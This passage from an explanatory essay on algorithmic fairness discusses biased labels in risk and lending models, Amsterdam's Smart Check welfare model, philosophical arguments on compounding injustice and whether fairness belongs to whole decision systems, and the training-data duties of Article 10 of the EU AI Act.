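Making the model fairer did reduce its accuracy, as measured by arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that arrests are the wrong standard, citing the racial gap in drug arrests among other evidence. Some of the people the adjusted model appears to misjudge may be more likely than others to be arrested but no more likely to offend.

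This is a good reason to distrust the measured loss of accuracy, but the paper does not show that the true loss is zero. Nobody knows which defendants reoffended without being caught, so the claim about accuracy on actual offending rests on argument rather than measurement. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think judges should care most about violent crime, yet the study of violent incidents in 16 states found that police made arrests less often when the offender was Black. Equalising the ratings could therefore correct for errors in the records of drug offences but make predictions of violence worse.

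Their mortgage example, from an earlier study by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou, shows more plainly how a loss of accuracy can come from the label. The model learned from lenders' past decisions to approve or refuse applications. Adjusting it for fairness raised its approvals of Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494, and of other applicants from 148,611 to 157,679. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points for Black applicants and 2 points for others. But accuracy here means agreement with the lenders, so approving anyone a lender had refused counted as an error. The figures do not measure how many of these people would have repaid.

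### Fairness as continuing repair

Amsterdam's correction worked on the applications the city used to test it but failed on later ones. In *Bias and Miscomputation*, Manganini (2026) argues that fairness depends on maintaining and repairing a system while people use it. She rejects the more common view that unfair predictions come from poor design choices, especially about data, and that better choices would prevent them.

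Manganini first asks what makes a model's output an error. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that a person's past additions fit many different rules, so they cannot show which rule the person was following. Manganini extends this puzzle to computers and concludes that appealing to the designer's intentions cannot solve it. She proposes that a system works correctly when it meets requirements that its various users come to agree on. Those requirements conflict and change, and a model's outputs can affect its later inputs, so nobody can settle at the design stage what will count as fair.

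The emphasis on maintenance suits Smart Check, which passed the city's main test before it failed in use, and models whose predictions alter the data they later learn from. But design still matters. Using medical cost to measure illness was a mistake from the start, and maintenance would not have helped until someone changed the label. Convergence is also a doubtful standard if it leaves out the people being judged. Amsterdam's officials could have agreed completely about Smart Check while the Participation Council still opposed it.

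In *Data speak but sometimes lie*, Manganini, Corsi and Primiero develop a logic for drawing conclusions from records that contain more errors about some groups than others. They base it on Ulam games, a version of twenty questions in which the person answering may lie a limited number of times. A model's features are like the answers, and errors in the data are like the lies.

Suppose a lender receives reports on whether an applicant paid a particular debt. The reports are always correct for people in group A, but for each person in group B, at most one report may be false.

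| Reports | Conclusion in A | Conclusion in B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Missed | Undecided |
| Missed, missed | Missed | Missed |
| Missed, paid, paid | Cannot occur | Paid |

A lender that treated a single report of a missed payment as proof would be right about everyone in A but misjudge some people in B. With two reports, the conclusion is equally secure in both groups, because it would be wrong only if both reports were false.

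The lender might also treat the first report as probably true and change its mind after two reports that the applicant paid. In ordinary deductive logic, extra information never removes a conclusion. *Reasoning With Bias*, by Manganini and Primiero, lists the ability to withdraw conclusions, called non-monotonicity, as one of four requirements for a logic of biased predictions.

This approach repairs a prediction without retraining the model or correcting its data. But it requires outside evidence of how many errors to allow for in each group, as is the case with biased labels. When the result is "undecided", someone must also gather more evidence or choose who gets the benefit of the doubt.

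### When the data are accurate

None of these repairs would answer Ana's complaint that an accurate prediction makes her bear the effects of past exclusion from credit. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that accurate data record. She argues that an institution compounds an injustice if it uses the effects of that injustice as a reason to make the victim worse off. One of her examples is an insurer that charges women more if their partners have beaten them, because they are more likely to be hurt again. The insurer may be right about the risk, but it adds to the harm the violence has done.

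Hellman treats this as a reason against such a decision, but one that other reasons can outweigh. The principle needs that qualification because past injustice contributes to many differences in income, health and education. A lender that ignored all of these would approve loans that people could not repay, and the resulting debts could harm them too. The lender would also struggle to tell which applicants' difficulties came from injustice. Hellman's principle gives Ana a real complaint, but it does not by itself entitle her to the loan.

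Eidelson's *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021) separates this complaint from a concern about how predictions affect society. When merit, as an institution defines it, is unevenly distributed, a more accurate selection procedure reproduces that pattern more closely.

Suppose a college has 400 places and 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 500 applicants would succeed, and in group B, 300 would. A lottery among all the applicants would give B about 200 places. If the college instead held the lottery among those who passed a test that correctly identified 70 per cent of the applicants who would succeed and 70 per cent of those who would not, B would get about 183. With a perfect test, B would get about 150. Better prediction therefore widens the gap between the groups, even though a perfect test makes no mistakes about individuals.

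One college may have little effect on society, but if every college, employer and bank selected people in the same way, the members of B would have less money and influence, and their children would start with fewer advantages. This is a concern even if nobody can trace an applicant's disadvantages to a particular wrong. People must still judge how much accuracy is worth giving up, since in the example both the lottery and the weaker test admit more students who will fail.

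Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) proposes considering reforms beyond changes to the model. What Green calls a "formal" approach covers only whether the model treats people equally at the moment of decision. A "substantive" approach covers the social conditions that produce differences between groups, and the reasons the decision does so much harm to people who come off badly. Under this second approach, a county worried about unequal risk scores could invest in the neighbourhoods where people face the greatest risk, detain fewer people, or reduce the damage that detention does to people's jobs and families. It would consider whether a model could help only after considering these reforms.

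Amsterdam's critics made similar suggestions. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The city would then use prediction to help people instead of investigating them, and a false positive would do much less harm. Members of the Participation Council were more worried about benefits that failed to keep up with the cost of living.

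Green's approach can address causes that changing a model cannot, but a county can't end segregation quickly. Meanwhile, judges still have to decide whom to release, with or without a risk score, and it matters whether they are wrong more often about one group than another.

### Is the fairness of algorithms the wrong question?

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further than Green. He helped write the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, and describes writing it as an exercise in disillusionment. He argues that fairness belongs to whole systems of decision-making, including officials, rules and rights of appeal, and that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people.

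His best evidence comes from Kentucky. When the state introduced risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial, white defendants benefited more than Black ones, although the tool was no more racially biased than judges' own discretion. Judges in mostly white rural counties responded by releasing more people, while judges in more racially mixed urban areas changed their decisions less. Within the same county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. An audit of the scores alone would not have predicted the disparity.

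Narayanan also thinks that comparing groups distracts from other wrongs. Even if COMPAS had equal error rates, we could still ask whether a state should jail people for crimes they might commit. In a survey, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify such people.

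Hiring software can pass a test for bias and still fail to predict how well applicants would do the job. Software that scored people at random would treat groups equally on average, but it would be useless to employers and insulting to applicants. Companies advertise that their products have passed bias tests, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts performance at work. One video interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

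These examples show that fairness between groups is not enough, and that an algorithm's effects depend on how people use it. They do not show that an algorithm is the wrong kind of thing to measure for fairness. The link between scores and outcomes is sometimes close, as when the American hospital used predicted cost to identify patients for extra care.

Audits have also led to repairs, such as the new label that Obermeyer and colleagues developed with the health algorithm's manufacturer. Narayanan himself credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with changes to Facebook's advertising system and to a British police tool that disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods, and with Amazon's decision to scrap its recruiting tool. But he thinks such successes are few and that most other cases need better institutions, stronger rights of appeal or a political decision.

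The Smart Check case supports both sides. Its audits could not resolve the Participation Council's objection that the city should not use such a model at all. But they revealed the bias in the first model and among the caseworkers, showed that the correction had failed, and gave the city a reason to stop. Without them, Amsterdam might have kept using a model that its officials believed to be fair.

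### What the law requires of training data

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these lessons into legal duties. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must state what they assume the data measure, which should make them explain what a label such as arrests or medical costs is meant to represent. They must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias.

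These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as welfare, credit scoring and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026).

Article 10 of the EU AI Act will be most useful against errors in the data. If a bank's records are accurate but reflect past exclusion from credit, the bank would still have to check whether using them could lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.
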